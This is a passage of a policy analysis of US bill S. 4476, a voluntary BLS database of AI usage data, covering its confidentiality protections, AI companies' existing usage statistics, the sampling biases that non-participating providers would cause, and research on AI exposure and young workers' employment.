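The FOIA exemption limits what the public can request but does not stop the Labor Department from passing a company's figures to a regulator. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), the main confidentiality law for federal statistics, does restrict such uses. Congress passed it in 2002. Until then, BLS had to rely on measures such as policy statements, while the Census Bureau had long had statutory protection, according to the National Academies' *Protection of the Confidentiality of Data Providers’ Information*.

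CIPSEA, which is in the U.S. Code's title on Public Printing and Documents, applies when an agency acquires information under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. Officials may then use the information only for statistics, and they may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. An official who willfully makes a prohibited disclosure faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. S. 4476 has no penalty for leaks. But the Trade Secrets Act, a general law that BLS lists among its safeguards, also forbids officials to disclose companies' confidential statistical data.

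CIPSEA's definitions are broader than the bill's, which matters for the Ohio example. Under the U.S. Code, information is in identifiable form if a reader could reasonably infer whom it concerns "by either direct or indirect means". That seems to cover a rival working out a company's data by calculation, whereas a ban on attributing data to a company might not.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) would protect submissions only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) pledged to keep them confidential. The bill doesn't mention CIPSEA or require a pledge, but BLS could probably choose to make one, as it does in its surveys. Its *Confidentiality Pledge and Laws* sets out a standard promise to use responses "for statistical purposes only". BLS could make this pledge even though the program is voluntary, because nearly all of its surveys are voluntary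 too. The pledge could also cover aggregated data, because the respondent is the company, and a total for all of its users is still information about that company.

A pledge might be harder to reconcile with the bill's enforcement clause, which lets the Secretary take a company to court over false data. CIPSEA treats law enforcement against an identifiable respondent as a nonstatistical purpose. It makes an exception for prosecuting false submissions, but the U.S. Code limits that exception to statutes that authorize criminal or civil penalties for false statistical information. S. 4476 authorizes only an injunction, which courts don't ordinarily regard as a penalty. BLS might therefore be unable to use a company's submission as evidence in the only kind of case the bill allows. A court might read the enforcement clause as an implied exception, or BLS might write one into the pledge. Congress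 could resolve the problem more simply by applying CIPSEA expressly and stating how the two laws interact.

A pledge would also let BLS appoint outside researchers as agents under CIPSEA, working under official supervision and facing the same penalties for leaks as agency staff. They could study company-level figures that BLS had to keep out of the database, but could publish only results that protected the companies' confidentiality. The law also allows BLS to share confidential business data with the Census Bureau for statistical purposes, which would give the two agencies a practical way to coordinate.

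### Companies that stay out

Section 7, the ban on adverse inferences, stops federal agencies from treating a company's decision not to submit data as evidence against it. If the Federal Trade Commission were investigating a chatbot company, for example, its staff could not argue that the company must be hiding job losses because it had not submitted data.

The ban applies only to federal agencies, so members of Congress, state officials, investors and journalists could still draw their own conclusions. It also might not prevent favoritism, because an agency that gave participants extra points when they bid for a contract could argue that it had inferred nothing about nonparticipants.

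A company that submits some data but leaves out its age breakdown has not elected to stay out, so the bill does not clearly protect it from adverse inferences about the missing data. Sen. Mark Warner's office says the ban covers any adverse inference based on a company's "participation", which is broader than the bill's wording.

The bill also does not prohibit using a company's submitted figures against it. It expressly protects companies that decline to participate, but a regulator might later see the data of those that do. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against participating unless BLS offered a CIPSEA pledge.

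### Companies that submit false data

The bill's only sanction is a court injunction, which the Secretary may seek after determining that a participant's data are a "knowing and willful misrepresentation". A judge could, for example, order the company to correct its figures. The bill provides for no fines or damages. The general federal law against false statements to the government might still apply to a deliberate lie, but the bill doesn't mention it.

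The bill would not punish careless reporting. If a provider's software filed half of its customer-service automation under "writing", the figures would be badly wrong, but the Secretary could not get an injunction unless the company knew. Even if engineers had suspected the error and never checked, it would be hard to prove that the company willfully misrepresented the data.

The sanction probably doesn't cover selective reporting either. A company that submits its most flattering categories and omits the rest has not misrepresented the figures it sent, as long as it doesn't present them as complete. The Secretary also could not use section 8 against a company that sent data identifying its customers, unless the data were knowingly false. Those customers would have to rely on their contracts, which section 5(c) leaves intact, or on other laws.

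A company that lied would also be difficult to catch. The department would receive only totals, and the bill gives it no power to inspect the records behind them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says government analysts can ask an employer to explain a jump in the figures it reports for the jobs count, and can check reported employment against wage records. BLS would have no comparable outside record of how many people asked a chatbot for help with code. If a provider's coding share fell from 30% to 15% in one quarter, BLS could ask why, but the provider could decline to answer and leave the program.

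BLS might prefer to drop suspect figures without going to court, though the bill does not clearly allow that. If only three companies participated, dropping one company's figures would leave two companies, and BLS would then have to withhold their figures as well.

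## What AI companies already publish about how their products are used

Much of the data that S. 4476 would collect already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics on what people ask their AI systems to do, and Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use AI. These publications are a good guide to what companies would send BLS and to the trouble it would have combining the figures.

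### What each company reports

Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index each covered a single week. Starting with the June 2026 edition, the company samples conversations with Claude every day and releases monthly figures (Anthropic, 2026). In the new sample, which includes April and May, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Among work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% a draft email. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of Claude use, although those occupations account for 4% of US jobs.

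OpenAI publishes data on ChatGPT use in a series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. Practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Writing makes up 21% and coding help 4.6%.

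The October release also covers work in more detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities from O*NET. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of US work requests, thinking creatively for 15.6%, and writing up or recording information for 11.8%. Anyone can download the data and reuse them with credit, under the license set out in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

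Microsoft's main series estimates how many people use AI but does not cover what they do with it. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The US figure was 31.3%, which ranked 21st. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymized records from Microsoft's own products for how many people have computers and how much use happens on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The series would be useful background for BLS, but the number of users is not one of the bill's four listed categories.

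### How a conversation becomes a statistic

For the first version of Signals, OpenAI drew 100,000 messages a month from adults' accounts around the world. Software removes personal details from each message and passes it to a language model, along with earlier messages for context. The model then answers a fixed set of questions about whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work, whether the user wants information, wants ChatGPT to produce something, or just wants to express a feeling, which topic the message belongs to, and which of 332 O*NET activities fits it best. For example, if someone asks for a discounted cash flow analysis of a company that their firm wants to buy, the model chooses the activity "Calculate financial data". If no activity fits, it can answer "Unclear". OpenAI's researchers work with the labels and never read the messages.

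Anthropic uses much the same approach. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) described asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts. Anthropic also matches each conversation to a task and then to the occupation that typically performs it, so it can compare Claude use with official wage and employment figures.

That last step is easy to misread, because the person asking may not hold the job associated with the task. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The survey is not representative, so the gap may partly reflect who replied. Anthropic also suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. For example, a manager who debugs a spreadsheet macro would add to the share of computer tasks.

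OpenAI puts rare activities into an "Other" category, and Anthropic merges occupations with few survey responses into similar ones. OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts, so the published shares reveal almost nothing about any single message. The noise doesn't guarantee the same protection for everything one person or company sent. Because the bill concerns people and employers, BLS would need a stronger guarantee.

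Breaking the results down by place uses up the sample quickly. Suppose a small state accounts for 150 of the 100,000 messages in a month, and 20% of its messages are really about writing. The margin of error on that share, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 150) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

so the published figure could easily be 14% or 26%. Pooling 12 months would give 1,800 messages and cut the margin to about 1.8 points. The first version of Signals did pool a full year for its breakdown of topics by state. To report on Greater Cleveland every quarter, as the bill would allow, a company would need a much bigger sample. That should be feasible, since software does the classifying. iAfrica reports that Anthropic's January edition used a million consumer conversations and a million business requests.

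### Where errors get in

Some errors come from the categories themselves. OpenAI gives its classifier the example message "french revolution causes", labeled as researching historical or social issues. That is a work activity for a historian, but the message may well be a student's homework. OpenAI therefore publishes one table of activities for all US messages and another for work messages only. The accuracy of the second table depends on whether the model correctly excludes homework.

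The headings can mislead too. O*NET lists "Edit written materials or documents" under making decisions and solving problems. If OpenAI followed that grouping, a request to tidy up a paragraph counts toward the 21.6% of US work requests classed as decision-making. Someone who read only the headline might think these requests were all about major business decisions, such as whether to close a factory.

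Other errors come from the model that classifies the messages, and even a low error rate can badly distort the share of a small category. If translation made up 2% of messages, and the model caught all of it but also mislabeled 2% of everything else as translation, the published share would be almost 4%, about the same as if translation's share had actually doubled.

The usual way to check a model's labels is to have people label some of the same conversations by hand and compare the answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* reported an agreement of 0.82 for telling work from other kinds of use. Choosing among 332 activities is much harder, and two careful people could often disagree about which one fits. Privacy also limits this check, because the companies have promised not to read the messages they would most need to label.

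Surveys offer another check. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked a nationally representative sample of workers which of their tasks they used AI for. It concluded that measures built on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. For example, a lawyer who pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording is doing legal work, but the message alone may look like editing. One of the paper's four authors, David Deming, is also an author of the Signals data, so he is familiar with how the logs work.

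Figures can also change between releases. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that the October version of Signals shows a smaller rise in information-seeking than OpenAI's earlier data did. Anyone who combined the old and new series could mistake the revision for a change in how people use ChatGPT.

Outsiders have had little chance to study these problems using the companies' own records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the results independently. The company concedes that AI labs' published analyses often focus on the labs' own questions.

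### The study of other people's tasks

OpenAI's most interesting study for the purposes of the bill measures how often workers use AI for tasks outside their own occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), published in July, analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight groups of occupations, including engineering, sales, design and law. It found that 16.8% of the messages concerned a task historically associated with another occupation, 21.8% a task from the user's own occupation, and 61.5% generic work such as writing emails. Excluding the generic messages raises the first figure to 43.5%, but that percentage is based on only about 39% of the messages.

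The users had stated their roles when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a workplace plan, but the messages came from their individual accounts. The study therefore leaves out what they did in their workplace accounts, and it doesn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

To classify a message, the model first picked a broad O*NET activity and then a more detailed one from that activity or its five closest neighbors. Chin and Richmond then compared the detailed activity with the ones O*NET links to the user's occupation. An activity without a direct link still counted as the user's own if its description scored at least 0.80 for similarity to one that had a link, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They made some corrections by hand, such as moving editing into the generic group.

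A stricter cutoff than 0.80 would probably have raised the share of messages counted as another occupation's work. The researchers also dropped messages about occupations outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, which lowers that share. If Bick and colleagues are right about generic activities, some of the 61.5% should have gone into one of the other two categories.

The share of messages about other occupations' tasks differed greatly by occupation. It was 35.2% for designers and 18.5% for engineers. Marketing and engineering tasks were the most widespread among people in other fields. Among users with a typical volume of messages, the share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100, perhaps because a small firm has fewer specialists to ask. The heaviest users showed no consistent pattern, so I would not rely on that explanation.

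The study also has no baseline from before AI. Calculating financial data was one of the three most common finance tasks in all the other occupations, but salespeople, for example, presumably did some of that before AI when they worked out discounts. Chin and Richmond acknowledge they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI, or whether anyone used the output. In September, OpenAI's follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), examined which of these borrowed tasks become a regular part of people's AI use.

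### Why the figures cannot be added together

The three companies' main series differ in almost every respect that matters for pooling them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations or sessions | Messages | People |
| Categories | O*NET tasks and types of output | Broad topics and O*NET activities | None |
| Business customers | Separate figures for direct API traffic | Separate enterprise data | One figure for all users |
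| Age | No breakdown in the June report | Self-reported age bands | Working-age people only |

Computer and mathematical tasks make up about 30% of Claude use, and coding help makes up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. An average of the two figures would not be meaningful because they measure different things. Anthropic's category covers the tasks of a whole family of occupations, while OpenAI's covers a topic of conversation. Anthropic's research also includes Claude Code, its coding tool, while Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

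Even if the categories matched, BLS would need to know how much each product is used. The files in the first version of Signals contain shares and rankings but not totals. If ChatGPT handled ten times as many requests as Claude, coding would make up about 7% of their combined requests. If Claude's volume then doubled, that share would rise to almost 9%, even though nobody had changed what they used either product for.

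The unit a company counts matters as much. In Anthropic's data, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the company's product for longer tasks, takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Counting messages would give the first post 13 times the weight of the second, while counting conversations would weight them equally. As people hand longer jobs to AI agents, message counts could fall even as AI does more of the work.

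The companies' figures also depend on how narrowly they define each category of use. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities made up an average of 51.1% of work requests to ChatGPT in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. The ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations with Claude in November 2025, iAfrica reports. OpenAI sorts requests into 165 activities and Anthropic into much narrower tasks. Any ten items from a longer list tend to cover less, so the gap doesn't show that people use Claude for a wider range of things.

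Figures on business use are the hardest to combine. Anthropic's API figures cover only direct traffic, so they exclude companies that use Claude through a cloud provider. OpenAI warns that its individual data probably underrepresent business and technical use. This could explain why "interacting with computers", the O*NET heading that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of US work requests in a year, as programmers may have moved to Codex or to a competitor.

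OpenAI also publishes research on its business customers. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), released on December 2, examines how often they use OpenAI's most capable reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to those models per active user grew 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. OpenAI's report compares 19 departments, such as research and sales, so its results can't be matched to the O*NET activities in the individual data.

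### What is already public, and what a federal format would add

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish at least some of the data in three of the bill's four categories for Claude and ChatGPT. Both companies publish the mix of tasks people use these products for and how it changes over time. Both also publish figures by state, and Anthropic's dashboard covers every state and hundreds of occupations.

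 The dashboard still showed its June 26 update in mid-November, though, so it is less current than Signals.

Only OpenAI covers the fourth category, age, and its tables run in the opposite direction from the bill. They give each age group's share of the messages on a topic, whereas the bill asks for the mix of topics within each age group. A researcher can convert one into the other. Suppose users aged 18 to 24 sent 40% of writing messages and 35% of all messages, and writing made up 21% of all messages. Writing's share of the young users' messages would then be

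0.40 × 0.21 / 0.35 = 24%

This is only approximate, because the age figures leave out everyone who didn't give an age.

In some ways the companies already go further than the bill would require. They separate work from personal use, which the bill does not ask for, and a breakdown into 165 activities is far more informative than broad categories like "writing" and "research". Signals is also faster, since OpenAI published its September figures on October 26 but under the bill's 91-day rule could not submit a complete set for September until December 30.

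A common federal format would mainly make the companies' figures comparable. BLS could require all companies to use the same task categories and ask them to count the same unit. It could also ask for total volumes, although companies could decline to provide them. If it also collected hand-labeled test results, researchers would have some idea of how far to trust each category.

Pooling would also hide the gap in coding share between Claude's users and ChatGPT's, which readers can see today. BLS could not attribute data to a company, so its tables would show a single coding share for all participants. Researchers would still need the companies' own publications to tell whether a change in the federal figure came from people using AI differently or from people switching products.

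## Who would take part, and how gaps would skew the figures

The federal database would describe only the companies that chose to report. If people use those companies' products differently from other companies' products, the figures would be wrong for the country as a whole. The figures would also change whenever a company joined or left.

### Reasons to take part

The AI companies that endorsed the bill gave public-spirited reasons in statements published by Sen. Mark Warner's office. OpenAI said it wanted policy to rest on "evidence rather than speculation". Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance said the data would be useful to businesses as well as to researchers and governments. None of the endorsers promised in these statements to submit any data.

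OpenAI restated its support on October 5, 2026, at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Before the hearing, Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that OpenAI planned to send Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and that the council was working on its own AI legislation. A company facing a patchwork of local rules has an obvious reason to favor a federal framework, and the bill's findings mention reducing fragmentation across the states, but it is an inference that this is why OpenAI supports the bill.

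Companies may prefer a voluntary program because it might head off a compulsory one, but this is also an inference. The Conference Board comes closest to saying so. It calls the bill a "voluntary industry-supported approach" and expects some of the competing bills to worry businesses more, because they focus on job losses and in some cases require disclosure. If this is their motive, companies have a better reason to endorse the bill than to submit data. Each would gain if the program looked successful enough to make compulsion seem unnecessary, but would prefer that other companies supply the data.

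Companies might also take part to influence the standard, a more selfish reason that none of the endorsers' statements mentions. Any company can comment on the Labor Department's proposed task categories without taking part, but the earliest participants would probably have the most say in practice because BLS can only use data that companies are able to produce. If those participants all counted conversations, BLS would probably do the same, and a company that counts messages would have to convert its figures when it joined.

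The bill lists public trust among its purposes. A participant could announce that it was sending data, but BLS could not attribute any figures to it, so most of the trust would go to the industry in general, including companies that sent nothing. The Conference Board suggests that employers could use the database to spot changing skill needs and compare their own AI use with trends elsewhere, but they too could benefit without submitting any data, because the database would be public.

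### Reasons to stay out

The endorsers' statements don't discuss drawbacks, so the reasons to abstain are all inferences from the bill and from how the companies work.

Cost would matter least to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already sort conversations by task and publish the results. Another provider would have to build a classifier, test it and have lawyers review each submission. An ordinary employer might have to do more work. The Conference Board advises companies to make sure they know where their staff use AI, which tasks it supports or replaces and which employees it affects. That advice suggests many companies don't know yet.

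A provider's contracts with customers could also limit what it submits. Banks, hospitals and government contractors probably have the strictest agreements, so a provider might join the program and still leave out much of finance and medicine.

Companies might also worry that rivals would see their figures, or that the data would make them look bad. If AI use for customer service doubled in the same quarter that call centers cut thousands of jobs, a newspaper could easily print the two numbers side by side, even though they would not prove that AI caused the cuts. Pooling the data would hide which provider was involved, but the coverage could still reflect badly on the industry.

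Companies that already publish are therefore the most likely to join, since they have built the tools and have less left to reveal that would surprise people. A provider that has published nothing would face higher costs and more uncertainty about the public reaction. The participants would therefore probably not be representative of the industry.

### What a missing provider does to the numbers

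Suppose provider A handles 60% of workplace AI use, and half of that use is coding. Provider B handles the other 40%, and a tenth of it is coding. The true share of coding is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

If only A reports, the database shows 50%. If B joins a year later, the published figure drops to 34%. Coding seems to have fallen by 16 percentage points, even though nobody has changed what they do. (BLS would normally withhold a figure that came from only one or two companies, so in practice A and B would each have to be a group of companies. The arithmetic is the same.)

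The size of the error depends on how much use is missing and how different it is:

error = missing share × (reported coding share − missing coding share)

In this example, the error is 0.4 × (50 − 10), or 16 points. If B handled only 10% of workplace use, the error would be 4 points. If B's customers coded as much as A's, there would be no error, however large B was. But AI products seem to differ a lot in how much they are used for coding. Coding's share is far larger in Claude's figures than in ChatGPT's, and differences in how the companies categorize use probably don't explain the whole gap.

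A change in membership can also hide a real trend. Suppose coding's share rises by ten points at both providers during the year before B joins. The true figure goes up from 34% to 44%, but the database shows a fall from 50% to 44%.

Outside researchers could not correct this from the published data. Even if a researcher knew that B had joined and handled 40% of use, the drop from 50% to 34% could have different causes. A could have stayed at 50% while B came in at 10%. Or A's customers could have shifted away from coding, lowering A's figure to 40%, while B came in at 25%, since 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 is also 34. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would need separate figures for A and B, and BLS may not attribute data to a company. The companies' own publications would help only if they used the federal categories and covered the same customers.

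BLS would have each company's submission, so it could make the correction itself.

### What BLS could do about it

The simplest remedy is to publish a coverage rate, the share of all AI use that participants account for, so that readers could work out how wrong a figure might be. If participants cover 60% of use and report that half of that use is coding, coding makes up between 30% of all use (if none of the missing use is coding) and 70% (if all of it is). At 90% coverage, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

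The U.S. Senate text doesn't forbid this, but BLS would need to estimate total AI use, including use of products whose makers send it no data. It could make a rough estimate by asking a sample of workers which AI tools they use and how often. It would also need to publish the rate carefully, because if coverage jumped from 60% to 100% in the quarter when one company joined, readers would learn that company's share of AI use. A range such as "50% to 75%" would reveal less.

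BLS could also calculate each change using only companies that reported in both periods. In the example, only A did, so coding stays at 50% in both years and the false drop disappears. The 50% figure is still too high, but the trend is correct. If A's programmers moved to B, however, this method would show a decline in coding even though people had only switched products.

The bill allows a fixed panel, but BLS would have to avoid revealing the figures of a lone newcomer such as B. If it published the panel's 50%, the overall 34% and the coverage rates, anyone could calculate that B's share was 10%.

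The bill's two-year look-back could also help correct the figures. If B used it, BLS could add B's past data to the previous year's figures and revise the 50% down to 34%, so the series would correctly show no change. But Sen. Mark Warner's office says a company "may elect" to send past data, so BLS could not require it. And because the look-back covers only two years, a company that joined three years into the program could not fill in the first year.

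The most ambitious option is to weight the submissions so that they match a representative survey. Suppose half of A's use comes from programmers, who spend 90% of it on coding, and half comes from other workers, who spend 10% of it on coding. B has no programmers, and its customers resemble A's other workers. If a survey found that programmers account for 30% of all workplace AI use, BLS could weight A's data accordingly:

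0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

That is the right answer even though B has not submitted anything, but it depends on B's customers behaving like the non-programmers at A. If B specialized in something like translation for hospitals, no weighting of A's data would reveal it. The method also needs a breakdown by occupation, which the bill's list omits. Age and place are poor substitutes, because programmers and accountants of the same age often live in the same cities.

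The bill probably also permits weighting, because it requires the database to contain data "derived from submissions" without specifying how BLS should combine them. Its findings mention "complementary data published by the Federal Government". The bill provides no money for a new survey, however.

### A precedent in cybersecurity

Congress has asked companies to share data voluntarily before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a process for companies and government agencies to exchange information about cyberattacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched a system for this called Automated Indicator Sharing. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also known as CISA, runs the system. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information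 Sharing* (2025) includes these figures:

| Year | Participants | Of which non-federal | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by about two-thirds after 2020. Even before that, most participants only received data. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared anything in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that smaller companies and agencies lacked the staff to put their information into the required format.

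The last column shows the same problem as the example of A and B. The total collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million items, stopped taking part. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Someone who saw only the totals might think that cyber threats had nearly vanished in 2022 and grown tenfold in 2024.

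The comparison with S. 4476 is imperfect, and some differences favor the newer bill. The cyber system needs a live technical connection with each participant, and its operators tried to recruit hundreds. BLS would need only occasional tables from perhaps a dozen large providers, at least two of which already produce something similar. The 2015 act also protects sharing between companies, so the decline of one government system does not show that the whole law failed. In 2023 the congressional watchdog GAO reported that all seven federal agencies involved had developed the policies the act required. The private participants who gave the inspector general feedback for the 2025 report found the system useful, though only 10 of the 135 participants asked replied.

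Other differences make S. 4476 look weaker. Participants in the cyber system get threat data that helps them protect their own networks, yet few contributed. The Warner–Budd database would be open to everyone, including companies that submit nothing. The 2015 act also gives companies legal protections when they share, which businesses value highly. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the act for ten years, citing the legal certainty it provides. The act has lapsed and been revived several times since its original term ended in 2025, and it is due to expire again on December 11. S. 4476 exempts submissions from public records requests but leaves companies exposed to claims under their contracts.

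Gaps would also do more harm in the Warner–Budd database than in a shared list of attackers' addresses, where the remaining entries are as useful as before when a company stops sharing. If a provider stopped reporting its mix of tasks, the database's overall percentages would become misleading.

The inspector general repeatedly blamed the cyber system's troubles on poor outreach and too few staff. The system had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 its manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it. BLS could easily end up in the same position, since S. 4476 would have it run a program that depends on recruiting companies but would provide no money for doing so.

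### The case for asking rather than requiring

A voluntary program still has advantages. It is easier to agree on, and four of the biggest AI companies have endorsed this one, although the bill is still in committee. It would also cost less, because companies that can produce the figures cheaply would send them, while a small firm that would have to build a reporting system from scratch could decline. A compulsory law would have to define who must report and what counts as compliance, and companies would have more reason to dispute both definitions.

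Voluntary data can also be very good. The Conference Board points to O*NET, which contains voluntarily submitted information on about 1,000 occupations, and most BLS surveys are voluntary too.

But these collections draw on many workers and employers, so no single refusal matters much. If one hospital declines to describe what its nurses do, another can describe much the same work. There are only a few large AI providers, though, and if OpenAI declined to take part, BLS could not find another company with ChatGPT's users.

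## What AI use can and cannot show about employment

Even a complete record of AI use would show only what people use AI for. To find out how that use affects jobs, researchers have to combine the record with data on hiring, layoffs and employment, then rule out other reasons the two might move together.

### One rise in AI use, three outcomes

Suppose the Labor Department creates a category for customer service, and that category's share of AI interactions doubles in a year. Now take a call center with 1,000 agents who each handle 40 inquiries a day. AI lets each of them handle 50, and about 30% of agents quit in a normal year. The company could respond in at least three ways:

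| Response | Agents after a year | Inquiries per day | Hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 800 | 40,000 | 240 | 200 |
| Serve more customers | 1,000 | 50,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Hire more slowly | 800 | 40,000 | 100 | 0 |

Customer service's share of AI use could double in each of three cases. In the first, a company lays off 200 agents in January and then replaces everyone who quits. In the second, it keeps its staff and answers more questions, perhaps by opening on weekends. In the third, 300 agents quit and it replaces only 100 of them.

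Headcount would distinguish the second case from the others, but it would not distinguish layoffs from slower hiring, because both leave 800 agents. To tell those two apart, researchers need separate counts of hires, layoffs and resignations. They also need to know how much work the company does. If better service attracted enough customers to raise inquiries to 60,000 a day, the company would need 1,200 agents, and AI would have increased employment.

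None of these figures would prove that AI was responsible. The call center might have shrunk because its customers left or because the company moved the work abroad. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, such as similar employers that don't use AI or workers whose jobs AI affects less.

### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known comparison of this kind uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. (Erik Brynjolfsson is also one of the bill's endorsers.)

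They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could speed up. Their main measure gives an O*NET task full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need additional tools. This measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

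1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

That 19% shortfall, the study's headline figure, is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost, which was 11%. The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The study finds no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose about 4%. The separation rate for exposed young workers, which covers resignations and layoffs, fell at least as much as the rate for less exposed young workers. The difference in employment between the two groups came from hiring, as in the third call center.

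Slower hiring quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year. An employer that recruits fewer graduates will soon have fewer workers in that age group, even if it dismisses no one. But this happens in any hiring slowdown, whether or not AI caused it.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Education is the most difficult complication for an AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18% to 9%. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education, or if demand for graduates weakened for some reason other than AI, 9% is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

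Timing also makes it hard to link job losses to AI, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT came out. Young workers' relative employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak, and roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after exposed jobs had returned to their earlier position.

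The ADP firms also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration.

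*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, finds a similar pattern in government records that match workers to employers. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, and was stable in less exposed industries. Again, the main cause was a drop in hiring. The paper estimates that changes in interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

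The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts slight doubt on AI use as the cause, because few employers could have reorganized entry-level work around a chatbot within a few months. Employers might have paused recruiting because they expected to need fewer people, but the timing also fits a slowdown that was already under way.

Probably the strongest objection to an AI explanation is that similar declines happened before generative AI existed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) apply the same exposure scores to earlier downturns. They measure how far young workers' employment in exposed industries fell behind their employment in other industries, then subtract the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. In 21 states with long enough records, the recent decline by this measure is about 16%, compared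 with about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% after the 2008 financial crisis.

The two earlier episodes show that young people in office-type industries can lose ground for ordinary economic reasons, and that a gap of this size is not by itself evidence of an effect from AI. They don't show that AI is irrelevant now. In both episodes, exposed industries lost older workers too, whereas this time older workers' employment appears to have held up and there wasn't a recession.

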